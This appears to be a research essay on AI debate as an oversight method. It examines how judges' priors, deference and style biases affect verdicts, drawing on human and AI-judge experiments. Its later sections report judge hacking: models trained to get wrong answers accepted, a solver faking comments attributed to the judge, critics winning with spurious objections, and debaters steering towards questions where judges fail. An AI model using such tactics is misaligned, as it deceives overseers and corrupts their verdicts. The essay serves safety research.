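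Under the formula, stubbornness also depends on the debate. A judge who is 99% sure of the false answer will reach the right verdict in about 2 of every 100,000 debates at d′ = 1, in 10% at d′ = 2, and in 49% at d′ = 3. An experimenter who used only weak debates would count this judge as an inflexible.

### Better on average, worse where it matters

A prior helps a judge if it is calibrated, meaning that the judge is right on 70% of the questions where they feel 70% sure. At d′ = 1, using a calibrated 70% prior raises accuracy from 69% to 75%.

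However, this judge's extra errors fall on the questions where the prior is wrong. These are 30% of the questions, but at d′ = 1 they account for three-quarters of the judge's mistakes. The judge errs on 64% of them, against 31% for a neutral judge. If judges share the prior, they are all prone to fail on the same questions, and a single accuracy figure for the whole set will look reassuring.

The gain also disappears quickly if the prior is overconfident. At d′ = 1, a judge who always starts at 70:30 does better than a neutral judge only if the prior is right on at least 60% of the questions. If the prior is right on half, accuracy falls to 64%. Debate is meant for questions on which people's judgement is unreliable, so there is little reason to expect their priors to be calibrated.

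### When the prior changes how arguments read

So far the judge has used the prior only as a starting point and then read both sides fairly. With confirmation bias, the prior would also affect the weight of the arguments in the formula. Recchia and colleagues describe this bias as an inclination to favour information that confirms existing beliefs and to disregard or undervalue conflicting data. Edwards (1996) calls the finding that people with opposing beliefs disagree about how strong the same evidence is the "prior belief effect".

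The most direct recent evidence is in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2026). Participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each claim. They could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their own beliefs affected the ratings more than argument quality did. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) puts the effect of belief at roughly three times that of quality in the first experiment.

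In the third experiment, the researchers wrote left-leaning and right-leaning versions of arguments that contradicted themselves. The two versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics. Differences in the evidence can hardly explain this, since both versions contained the same evidence.

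In a follow-up with 112 Americans, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than self-contradictory ones on a six-point scale. Ratings were 1.2 points higher when participants considered the claim itself "extremely true" than when they considered it "extremely false". This comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of belief, because it sets the widest possible difference in belief against a difference in quality that the researchers chose. Worse arguments would have produced a larger effect of quality. FORRT lists one successful replication of the Deans-Browne and Singmann paper, but the replication, *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), came from the same laboratory and reused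 the same good arguments.

People could give these ratings and still reason well. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues point to a Bayesian account by Hahn and Oaksford in which prior beliefs should affect how good an argument seems. Someone who is sure that stepping back from mirrors works has some reason to suspect an error in a proof that it doesn't. But they would be wrong to count that belief twice, first by rating the proof lower and then by weighing the belief against the lowered rating. A quality rating can't show whether someone does this. Participants also saw only one argument per claim, with no opposing reply, and gave no verdict.

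Both the 2024 and the 2025 study found that belief shifted the ratings of better and worse arguments by about the same amount, which suggests that a distortion would enter the formula through L rather than d′. But when *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) reduced the ratings to two categories and applied signal detection theory, it found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling good arguments from bad. The paper attributes the discrepancy to the different assumptions behind the two analyses, so neither result is a firm basis for further conclusions.

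Prior beliefs also bias AI judges. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute 88% of the failures they analysed to judges inflating the ratings of arguments the judges believed. Even when told to judge only the rhetoric, models gave bare assertions they had learned to believe 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness, and gave well-made opposing arguments 1 or 2. The researchers also found the effect in debate judging.

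Whether a judge counts the prior once or repeatedly matters most in long debates. Suppose each round brings independent evidence with a sensitivity of 0.5. The combined sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it reaches 1 after four rounds and 2 after sixteen. If a judge's prior favors the wrong answer 70:30 and the judge counts it only once, the judge is right 7% of the time after one round, 36% after four and 72% after sixteen.

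Suppose the judge also reads each round as too favourable to the false answer by 0.2 in log-odds, a factor of about 1.2 in the odds. An average round moves a fair reader only 0.125 towards the truth, so this judge drifts towards the false answer. Accuracy is 3% after one round, 13% after four and 15% after sixteen, and it never passes 16% however long the debate goes on. More rounds correct a wrong prior only if the distortion in each round is smaller than the distance an average round moves a fair reader towards the truth.

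Martins and Galam reason that a person's own opinion is not new information, so in principle it should matter only as prior knowledge. But because people are known to change their minds slowly, they also ran simulations in which each person's opinion counted as fresh evidence in every discussion. In groups of three that exchanged views once per meeting, a stubborn minority could win over the majority only if people did not count their own opinions as evidence. A debate judge who counted a 70% prior afresh in each of three rounds would behave like one who started 93% sure.

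Caution has a similar effect, even when the judge favours neither side. A judge who gives every argument half the weight it deserves will treat a 70:30 prior as if it were 84:16. If the prior favours the wrong answer and d′ = 1, this lowers the judge's accuracy from 36% to 12%.

### Measuring k in a single judge

Nobody appears to have measured k for a judge of AI debates, but a study to measure it would be fairly simple. Researchers would have people without the prior judge many debates, then keep the debates that split these judges about evenly. People with the prior would then judge the same debates, and k would be the share of their verdicts that went to A.

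Verdicts are a safer test of balance than ratings of the arguments. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, yet their arguments against those beliefs got better ratings in side-by-side comparisons. The study also found that the second speaker has an advantage when debaters take turns. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both sides write at the same time, and they produced each debate with the arguments in both orders. Without such precautions, part of what looks like k could be a preference for whoever speaks last.

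In their second experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann had half the participants rate the arguments before reporting their beliefs, to test whether asking judges about their beliefs first makes those beliefs more important to them. According to Hedrih, the order made no apparent difference.

The result would need careful interpretation, because k depends on how much judges' impressions vary as well as on their prior. A judge who always picks the likelier answer would follow even a 51% prior whenever the arguments balanced exactly, so k would be 0 or 1. Intermediate values arise because judges get different impressions from the same transcript. If the weight they give to a balanced debate varies with standard deviation σ, and M is their prior log-odds in favour of A, then k = Φ(M/σ). A value of 0.30 could come from judges who lean 70:30 against A with σ = 1.6, or from judges who lean 60:40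 against A with σ = 0.8.

Recording probabilities before and after the debate would separate the effect of the prior from confirmation bias. If the debate moves neutral judges from 50% to 67%, it adds 0.69 to their log-odds. Judges who start at 30% and read the same transcript fairly should end at 46%. If they end at 38% instead, they gave the arguments about half the weight that neutral judges did. Repeating the test with A and B exchanged would show whether they discount all arguments or only unwelcome ones.

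The hardest part may be finding neutral judges, since some questions have hardly any. Statistical models can estimate people's leanings from their responses to many arguments. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) adapts a method from exam research that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. The leanings it found in debate audiences matched people's reported political affiliations, although its best version predicted only 62.6% of responses, where guessing would get 50%. But this method relies on people leaning in different directions. If every judge leans towards B, their verdicts look the same as if A's arguments were weak.

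If all the judges share a prior, researchers could create a difference by picking an unfamiliar question, giving a random half of the judges misleading background information, and comparing the two halves on the same debates. Random assignment would rule out other differences between the groups. But a belief formed ten minutes ago is probably easier to change than one based on years of looking in mirrors, so the k measured this way would likely understate the bias.

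## What happened when judges' beliefs were recorded before the debate

In two experiments, human judges recorded their beliefs by answering a question before they read an AI debate, then answered it again afterward. The debates in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, were about COVID-19 claims, while those used by Carro and colleagues were about scientific and technological developments that few people follow.

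### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121, which experts had checked against journal articles. In each debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. Both could cite web pages from a prepared pool, which included misinformation that supported the false answers. The judge saw only the arguments and could question either debater in each of three rounds. Before and after the debate, the judge gave a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o was also the consultant. After dropping incomplete and rushed sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and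 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The 15.2-point improvement for mainstream judges given in the paper's abstract is the gap between their accuracy after debate and their accuracy after consultancy. Of that gap, 6.9 points come from debate making them more accurate, 7.5 points from consultancy making them less accurate, and the rest from a small difference at the start. The corresponding gap for sceptics has a p-value of 0.2, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up 20% of the time if there were no real difference.

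The comparison with consultancy has another weakness. The judges did their consultancies first, and the researchers then invited 51 of the 68 to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were probably better than average at weighing arguments. The seven-point gain doesn't depend on this comparison, but it comes from the same selected group.

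Debate also made the judges' stated probabilities more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges' score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. With consultancy, where they talked to a single consultant, it worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, so they would have scored better by always saying 50%.

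### Whether the two groups disagreed about the claims

In the debates, the sceptics started only 2.2 points behind, which suggests that their beliefs had not misled them much about these particular claims. Many of the claims had little to do with what divided the groups, such as the claims that flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses and that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. When a claim was related, sceptical beliefs could help. For example, someone who doubts that any mask works will readily accept the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

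Rahman and colleagues tried to give judges relevant claims by having GPT-4o match up to 15 claims to the survey questions each judge had answered, but it matched them by subject, not by whether the judge's belief pointed to the wrong verdict. The groups may also have disagreed a lot and made their mistakes on different claims, which similar averages would hide. In either case, a judge's scepticism is a poor guide to whether that judge began a given debate right or wrong, so the equal gains don't show that debate can overcome a false prior.

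In the paper's regression, mainstream and sceptical judges were almost equally accurate after debate. The odds of a correct verdict were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 1.71. If sceptics are right 69% of the time, that interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 61% to 79% for mainstream judges.

The judges' confidence in their first answers is a better measure of their priors. After debate, judges who had started with a confidence of 40 or less were right 77% of the time, those between 40 and 70 were right 67% of the time, and those above 70 were right 71% of the time. The rates at which they changed their answers imply that the three groups' accuracy before debate was about 57%, 56% and 70%. Debate added roughly 20 percentage points for the least confident judges, 11 for the middle group and 1 for the most confident. The least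 confident group was small, apparently about 30 debates, so its gain is uncertain. But more than half the debates had a judge from the most confident group, and debate barely changed those judges' accuracy even though about 30% of their first answers were wrong.

### Ten technologies that few people know well

Carro and colleagues wrote their materials so that each specific question was tied to a general belief. For each of ten topics, judges first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that people have or have not achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Earth. The researchers call judges who chose the true statement grounded and the others erroneous. All judges then chose between two specific statements. In the fusion example, these were that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, or that it had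 never sustained fusion reactions. The second fits the false general statement. Across the human experiments, the general and specific answers matched in 67% of cases.

Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Each copy had to argue from the general statement that fitted its side. Each participant judged only one debate, so nothing they learned in one could affect how they judged another.

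Among the 92 judges who answered the same specific question before and after the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). The published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| | Grounded judges (47) | Erroneous judges (45) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the debate | 29 (62%) | 9 (20%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 6 | 13 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Right after the debate | 33 (70%) | 20 (44%) |

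Part of the overall rise reflects the low starting point, since judges who replaced their first answers with coin flips would also have risen from 41% to about 50%. The final 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

The direction of the changes is better evidence that the arguments helped. Of the 23 judges who changed their answer, 19 corrected it and 4 abandoned a correct one. If being right had made no difference to who switched, about 13 or 14 of the 23 changes would have been corrections, because more judges started out wrong than right. In that case, 19 or more corrections would happen about 1.4% of the time.

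The sample is too small to say much about each group separately. An exact test on the 13 corrections and 2 reversals among erroneous judges gives a p-value of about .007. Carro and colleagues corrected for their many comparisons, which raises it to .163. The grounded judges' gain could easily be due to chance.

Erroneous judges improved more mainly because more of them started with the wrong specific answer. Among judges who did, debate corrected 13 of the 36 erroneous judges (36%) and 6 of the 18 grounded judges (33%). In this small sample, a false general belief made people more likely to start out wrong but not noticeably harder to correct.

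The judges were quite willing to change their minds in consultancy, where 34 of 80 changed their answer, a much larger share than in the debates. But 18 of them moved to the wrong answer and 16 to the right one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 in the debates. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy is weaker evidence than the changes within the debates, because samples of this size would produce such a gap by chance about a quarter of the time.

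Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to other questions about the same topic. A judge might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, then answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. Among 89 judges, 50.6% were right on the first question before the debate and 58.4% were right on the related question after it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections carry over, since 58.4% is close to the 57.6% who were right among judges who answered the original question again.

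The result is inconclusive. The interval for the related questions runs from 49% to 67%, which includes chance. The difference between the two debate conditions could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so transfer might be complete or largely absent. Because different questions were used before and after, some of the change may also be due to differences in difficulty.

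### AI judges told what to believe

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the same debates. Before the debate and with no assigned belief, the five commercial models they tested chose the correct statement 85% to 93% of the time. The researchers created grounded AI judges by writing a true general belief into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a task, and erroneous AI judges by writing in a false one. The table compares these models with the human judges. Each AI percentage comes from 198 verdicts.

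| Judge | Grounded, before and after debate | Erroneous, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 less accurate as judges when they had been told to hold a false belief. Claude's fall from 13% to 8% could be chance, although it fell from 15% to 6% when the final question was about a related subject. GPT-5.2's fall is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading debates, so it could get useful evidence from the transcripts. The instruction to hold a false belief reversed their effect.

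Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest correction, but it still gave the wrong verdict in four out of five debates when it had the false belief. No AI judge with the false belief ended above 27%, compared with 44% for people.

The results for small open models are weaker evidence about beliefs, because those models' verdicts depended heavily on which argument they read first. Grounded judges using Google's Gemma-3-4B were right 95% of the time when the true side went first and 29% of the time when the false side did. Order had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

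### Why an instructed belief may not behave like a human one

The wording of the prompts may be part of the explanation. Carro and colleagues told the AI judges to respond from their assigned perspective throughout, but also to change their view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The judges were also told to rely only on the assigned belief and the debate, and to ignore their general knowledge. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the instruction to respond from its assigned perspective, rather than weighing the arguments badly. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have interpreted the instructions as conflicting. The human judges had no assigned belief and no instruction to keep one.

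The human and AI judges also differed in what they knew before the debate. A person who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed may not have heard of Concorde, and a debater can supply that fact in a sentence. The AI judges' training data probably included the relevant facts, since these judges were highly accurate when they weren't assigned a belief. Carro and colleagues propose that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when it has to revise an existing belief. The judges' confidence fits this explanation. Before the debate, humans who answered incorrectly reported an average confidence of 61, while Claude judges that answered incorrectly averaged 83.

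A model can also go along with a false statement without treating it as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. In only 9% of its answers to simple questions did the model use the fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt as the source. This rate rose from 9% to 86% after they trained the model on documents about ten thousand other invented facts. Before that training, words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in a readout of the model's internal activity. An AI judge that reaches a wrong verdict may likewise be playing a role, though this experiment used one small model and gave it facts instead of assigning it beliefs.

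Playing a role can be enough to change a model's decisions. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that a belief given in the prompt shifted the choices of all ten models tested towards it, by 6.7 to 21.4 points with the most effective prompt. Instructed judges are therefore useful for studying how a biased prompt affects an AI judge, but direct comparisons with people suggest they may not be good stand-ins for biased people.

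In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 people in Britain read online comments on three topics, including universal basic income, and reported their views before and after. Six AI models then simulated each person. The models changed their views more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. When given a person's actual starting view, the models mostly showed no overall lean in either direction, but they could not produce realistic starting views from a description of someone's age, background and personality.

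The choice of model also affects how stubborn simulated judges appear. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Eight models played the person who had posted and judged whether each reply would have persuaded them. Their agreement with the real people was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked, which would make judges look too stubborn, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly erred by accepting replies that had failed, which would make them look too easily persuaded.

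Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the background and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. With these personas, it reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% without them and 70.1% for the humans. The personas did not make its verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating, which it matched in 66% of debates with a persona and 68% without one. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated, so most of the agreement came from both often being right.

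Carro's group used only AI judges in an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, and warned that they might not reproduce human judgement where prior beliefs matter. The later results support that warning. The 92 human verdicts are better evidence about people's shared priors than the thousands of AI verdicts.

### How far the starting belief decided the verdict

Judges' first answers predicted their final answers well. In the debates of Carro and colleagues, 34 of the 38 judges who began with the right specific answer kept it (89%). Of the 54 who began with the wrong one, 19 ended up right (35%). With a 70:30 prior and a sensitivity d′ of 1, the formula for a single judge gives almost the same figures, 91% and 36%.

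This match doesn't test the formula, because two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two percentages. But the fitted d′ suggests that these debates gave judges less information than the ones about hidden stories, where d′ was about 2. The estimate is rough because only four people abandoned a correct answer, and any d′ from about 0.2 to 1.5 would fit the data.

Debate corrected about a third of the people who started out wrong, so a prior doesn't settle every verdict. But a shared false prior can still do damage. Among human judges who started out wrong, the true answer won only 44% of verdicts after debate, so systems that choose which answer to defend would have learned from these judges to choose the false one.

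With 45 people, that 44% could be anything from about 31% to 59%. Carro and colleagues had two further groups who read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Adding the erroneous judges from those groups brings the total to 143, of whom 28% were right before the debate and 44% after it. This narrows the range to between 36% and 52%. The false answer probably still had the advantage, but a somewhat more informative debate might have removed that advantage.

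These judges had weak priors. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly so that people would not hold strong views, and a judge who has just guessed that quantum computers don't exist yet has little reason to defend the guess. Judges with long-held beliefs, such as the one about mirrors, may respond more like the confident judges of COVID-19 claims, whose accuracy barely changed, although those claims were less closely tied to the judges' general views.

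The questions were also easy in that an honest debater needed to establish only one well-documented fact. Once a judge accepts that Concorde carried passengers, for example, the right answer about American policy on supersonic flight follows almost immediately. Carro and colleagues describe the task as structurally simple and note that no domain experts checked their statements. In harder debates, the judge may be unable to follow the decisive step, and the prior would then have more influence.

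Finally, the debaters in both experiments were models that followed instructions to persuade but had not been trained on these judges' verdicts. The rule that debaters must argue from a general statement probably handicapped the false side further. For example, to defend a false detail about one fusion experiment, the debater had to maintain that controlled fusion had never been achieved. Carro and colleagues say that their results concern average claims, not the worst ones an adversary could choose. A debater free to choose its claim could pick a falsehood that fits what the judges already believe and that no single fact refutes.

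Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when debaters know the judge's beliefs, but only with AI judges. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when debaters knew their personas and 77.3% of the time when debaters did not, so the knowledge gave the false side no visible advantage. However, both sides had the same information, and neither had learned from earlier verdicts how to use it.

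## Biases common to all judges, and debaters that learn to use them

Recruiting equal numbers of people from both sides of an issue cancels a bias only if the bias depends on which side they take. Two people who disagree about masks may both assume that an advanced AI model is probably right and mistake a long, technical speech for a well-informed one. No mix of opinions about masks would cancel these biases. A debater that has never trained on verdicts may exploit them only by accident, but training that rewards wins encourages it to learn how.

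### Trust in the AI

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-option questions drawn from contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each answer, chatted with a model they knew was usually right, and then gave their probabilities again. Before the chat, half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate.

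Recchia and colleagues report that the model alone was right 75% of the time. Participants who only chatted with it were right significantly less often, 69% of the time, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time. The two groups together were right about 71% of the time, so people would have done better by copying the model.

We can't tell from overall accuracy whether people were judging for themselves or deferring to the model. Someone with no idea which of the model's answers were wrong would also score 69% by siding with it on 88% of the questions, and would score 73% by siding with it on 96%. But the arguments seem to have done more than increase trust, because they made participants more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Recchia and colleagues found no clear advantage across all questions.

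Their second study gave people more time: 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and then did their own research online. Half of them also got a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its claims. The list didn't help overall, but the study had a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

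Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more hopeful results, in which people chatting with a model did better than either people or the model alone. On factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. Perhaps many of them answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, though the pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations. Anyone who worked that way would catch only the errors they could have caught without help.

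A second debater seems to discourage blind deference. Khan and colleagues reviewed the 161 wrong verdicts that their human judges gave. In 14 consultancies, the judge had gone along with a wrong consultant who offered no plausible evidence, and they found no such case among the debates. But judges still made careless errors in debates, misreading the text or missing key evidence in 25 of them, compared with 11 consultancies.

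Those judges could not know which answer the model would have given. In a debate between a solver and a critic, judges do know, because the solver's answer is the one a user would get. A judge who has learned that the model is right on 75% of such questions should start at 75:25 in the solver's favour. With a sensitivity of d′ = 2, the formula for a single judge then predicts that they will catch 67% of the solver's wrong answers, compared with 84% for a judge who starts out neutral. If the model is right 95% of the time, a judge who starts at 95:5 will catch only 32%. Their overall accuracy would be 96%, one point better than accepting every answer.

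The judges in this calculation are rational. Even if they trust a model exactly as much as its accuracy justifies, they will accept a growing share of its remaining mistakes as it improves, unless the debates also become more informative.

### Style that sways verdicts

Liu and colleagues built their detective debates from four stories. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Each side gave an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. An AI model then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal with jargon, fallacies, extra length or anchoring (an early framing). The model wrote two versions for each side and technique, which produced 64 altered debates in addition to the four originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus if they named the culprit.

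The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater who would otherwise win half the time would win about 59% of debates when using a technique and about 41% when facing one.

The estimated effects of the individual techniques were 11.1 points for length, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of the four was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment is evidence that the techniques have an effect as a group, but it doesn't show which of them work.

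Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge every rewritten debate, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. Padding or jargon that hasn't been screened this way would probably sway people less. But training also reinforces whatever sways the judge, so screened debates may be a better guide than unscreened ones to what trained debaters would write.

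The judges named the culprit 52% of the time on average, with 63% when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but each story kept the same order throughout, so the two stories in which the accuser spoke first may simply have been easier. Either way, arguing for the truth shifted verdicts about two percentage points from an even split, while using the techniques shifted them more than eight.

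The same shift would reduce accuracy less in a more informative debate. In the signal detection model, moving a judge from 50% to 58.6% corresponds to 0.22 standard deviations of the judge's impression. If only the false side used a technique with this effect, a neutral judge's accuracy would fall from 69% to 61% at d′ = 1, and from 84% to 78% at d′ = 2.

If judges favor long speeches, both debaters can learn to give them. Neither then gains an advantage, and the judge just has more to read. One side still has an advantage if the rules give the debaters different roles, or if a technique helps the side that is wrong more than the side that is right. Fallacies may do this, since they give an apparent reason to a debater who has no good one.

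### How training enlarges a small bias

Judge hacking means winning debates by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in theory that such errors could let dishonest debaters win.

This can happen even if the judge gets no worse. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained small language models on school arithmetic problems, with no opposing debater, and rewarded them for convincing an AI judge that never changed. With one of the weaker judges, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 45% to 99%, while the smaller model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 9%. With the best judge, the share rose from 16% to 47% and accuracy stayed at 33%. The models had learned to produce the kind of wrong answer each judge accepted. In one example, every step was correct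 except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Models may also tend to side with the judge from the start. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the researchers recorded four models' views on 145 questions of morality and opinion. They then described a judge with the opposite leanings and asked each model which side it would prefer to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. The two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate than before a consultancy, while the Claude and Gemini models switched more often before a consultancy, so the prospect of an opponent did not consistently discourage switching.

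None of these models had trained on the judge's verdicts. Switching wasn't even a good strategy, because the real judge was an AI model that was told to stay objective and did not play the person described. The questions had no agreed answers, so siding with the described judge was not a mistake in itself. On a question like the one about the mirror, though, a debater with the same habit would choose to defend the misconception, and training on verdicts would then reward that choice.

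How far a slight advantage spreads can be worked out for a very simple kind of training. Suppose a tactic beats plain argument in a share k of debates, and that after each round of training it becomes as common as its share of the rewards in the round before. Let q be the share of debaters who use it. Two users collect the whole reward between them, and a user who meets a non-user collects k of it on average, so the tactic's new share is

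q′ = q² + 2kq(1 − q),

which is Galam's equation for pairs, with the tactic in place of opinion A. At k = 0.586, the rate implied by the detective debates, a tactic that starts in 1% of speeches is in most of them after 29 rounds and in 90% after 41.

The same equation applies to answers if the debaters can choose which one to defend. Among Carro and colleagues' erroneous human judges, the true answer won 44% of verdicts. At that rate, the share of debaters defending the truth would fall from half to under 10% in 18 rounds. If the real rate is above 50%, the debaters would move towards the truth instead.

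Beyond this simple rule, the comparison with Galam is only an analogy. In his model people convert one another, whereas here the debaters change. The length of a round depends on how much each update changes the debater, not on how often people talk. Galam also keeps k fixed, but here an opponent that learns a good reply will bring k back towards 1/2, and a debater that refines the tactic will push it further away. A language model can also learn to use a tactic on some subjects and not on others, so a single k for all debates may not be accurate for any of them.

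Stubborn people play a different part as well. Galam's are members of the population that is changing, whereas stubborn judges stand outside it and alter k. Suppose each debate gets one judge at random, a share s of the judges always vote for A, and the others give A a share k of their verdicts. A then wins s + (1 − s)k of the debates, which comes to half when

s = (1 − 2k) / (2(1 − k)).

This threshold is the same as Galam's offset threshold when nobody is stubborn for B, so at k = 0.30 the required stubborn share is again 29%. But falling short of it hurts A more in training than in Galam's pairs. In Galam's pairs, a stubborn share of 20% keeps support for A at 35%. In training, the same share raises A's share of the verdicts from 30% to 44%, which is still a minority, and the systems eventually stop defending A.

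### Steering the debate to where judges go wrong

Debaters influence which questions the judge answers. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, even if people are wrong about only one in a hundred of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters could concentrate on an unusual set of questions that falls mostly within that one per cent. A low error rate on ordinary questions would then be weak evidence of the judge's reliability in debates. In Carro and colleagues' account, Voudouris and colleagues likewise want debate to work even on the worst claims an adversary can reach.

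This matters for any attempt to show that debate is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, would need. UK AISI's summary of the paper lists good human input among the conditions, along with assurance that the debaters explore their options properly in training and a solution to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are too well hidden for an opponent to find. Even if these conditions are met, the conclusion covers only low-stakes settings, where no single mistake does serious harm.

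*Dodging systematic human errors* proposes a partial remedy. Alice argues that a statement is true. Bob argues against her and may overrule the human judge on a small, fixed share of questions. With ideal play, Alice can then win only if her case would survive that many human errors, wherever they fell. Someone still has to choose the set of questions from which the share is calculated, because the questions debaters steer towards may be very different from ordinary ones.

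One reader objected that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the debate, so that Alice could not establish true claims. Another asked how anyone could measure the human error rate on questions with no answer key. One suggestion in reply was to spend far more expert time on a sample of questions. Another was to raise the allowance until debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. This second method sets the allowance by how much error developers can tolerate rather than by how often people are wrong.

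### Two training experiments with AI judges

A single AI judge that never changes is an extreme case of shared bias, because the same errors can affect every verdict. Two groups have trained debaters with such a judge on mathematics problems, where verdicts can be checked against an answer key, and their results seem to contradict each other.

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model as the solver, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When there was no critic, the solver learned to insert comments made to look as if the judge or a critic had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its approval rose as the solver's accuracy fell.

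With a critic in the debate, the solver did not develop these habits. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the small difference in peak accuracy because nobody would know when to stop training on a task with no answer key.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less encouraging result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to beat the judge with spurious objections, and the hacking grew worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells and colleagues' solver could already do most of the problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to handicap it by limiting its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models. Because the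 experiments differed in several ways, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

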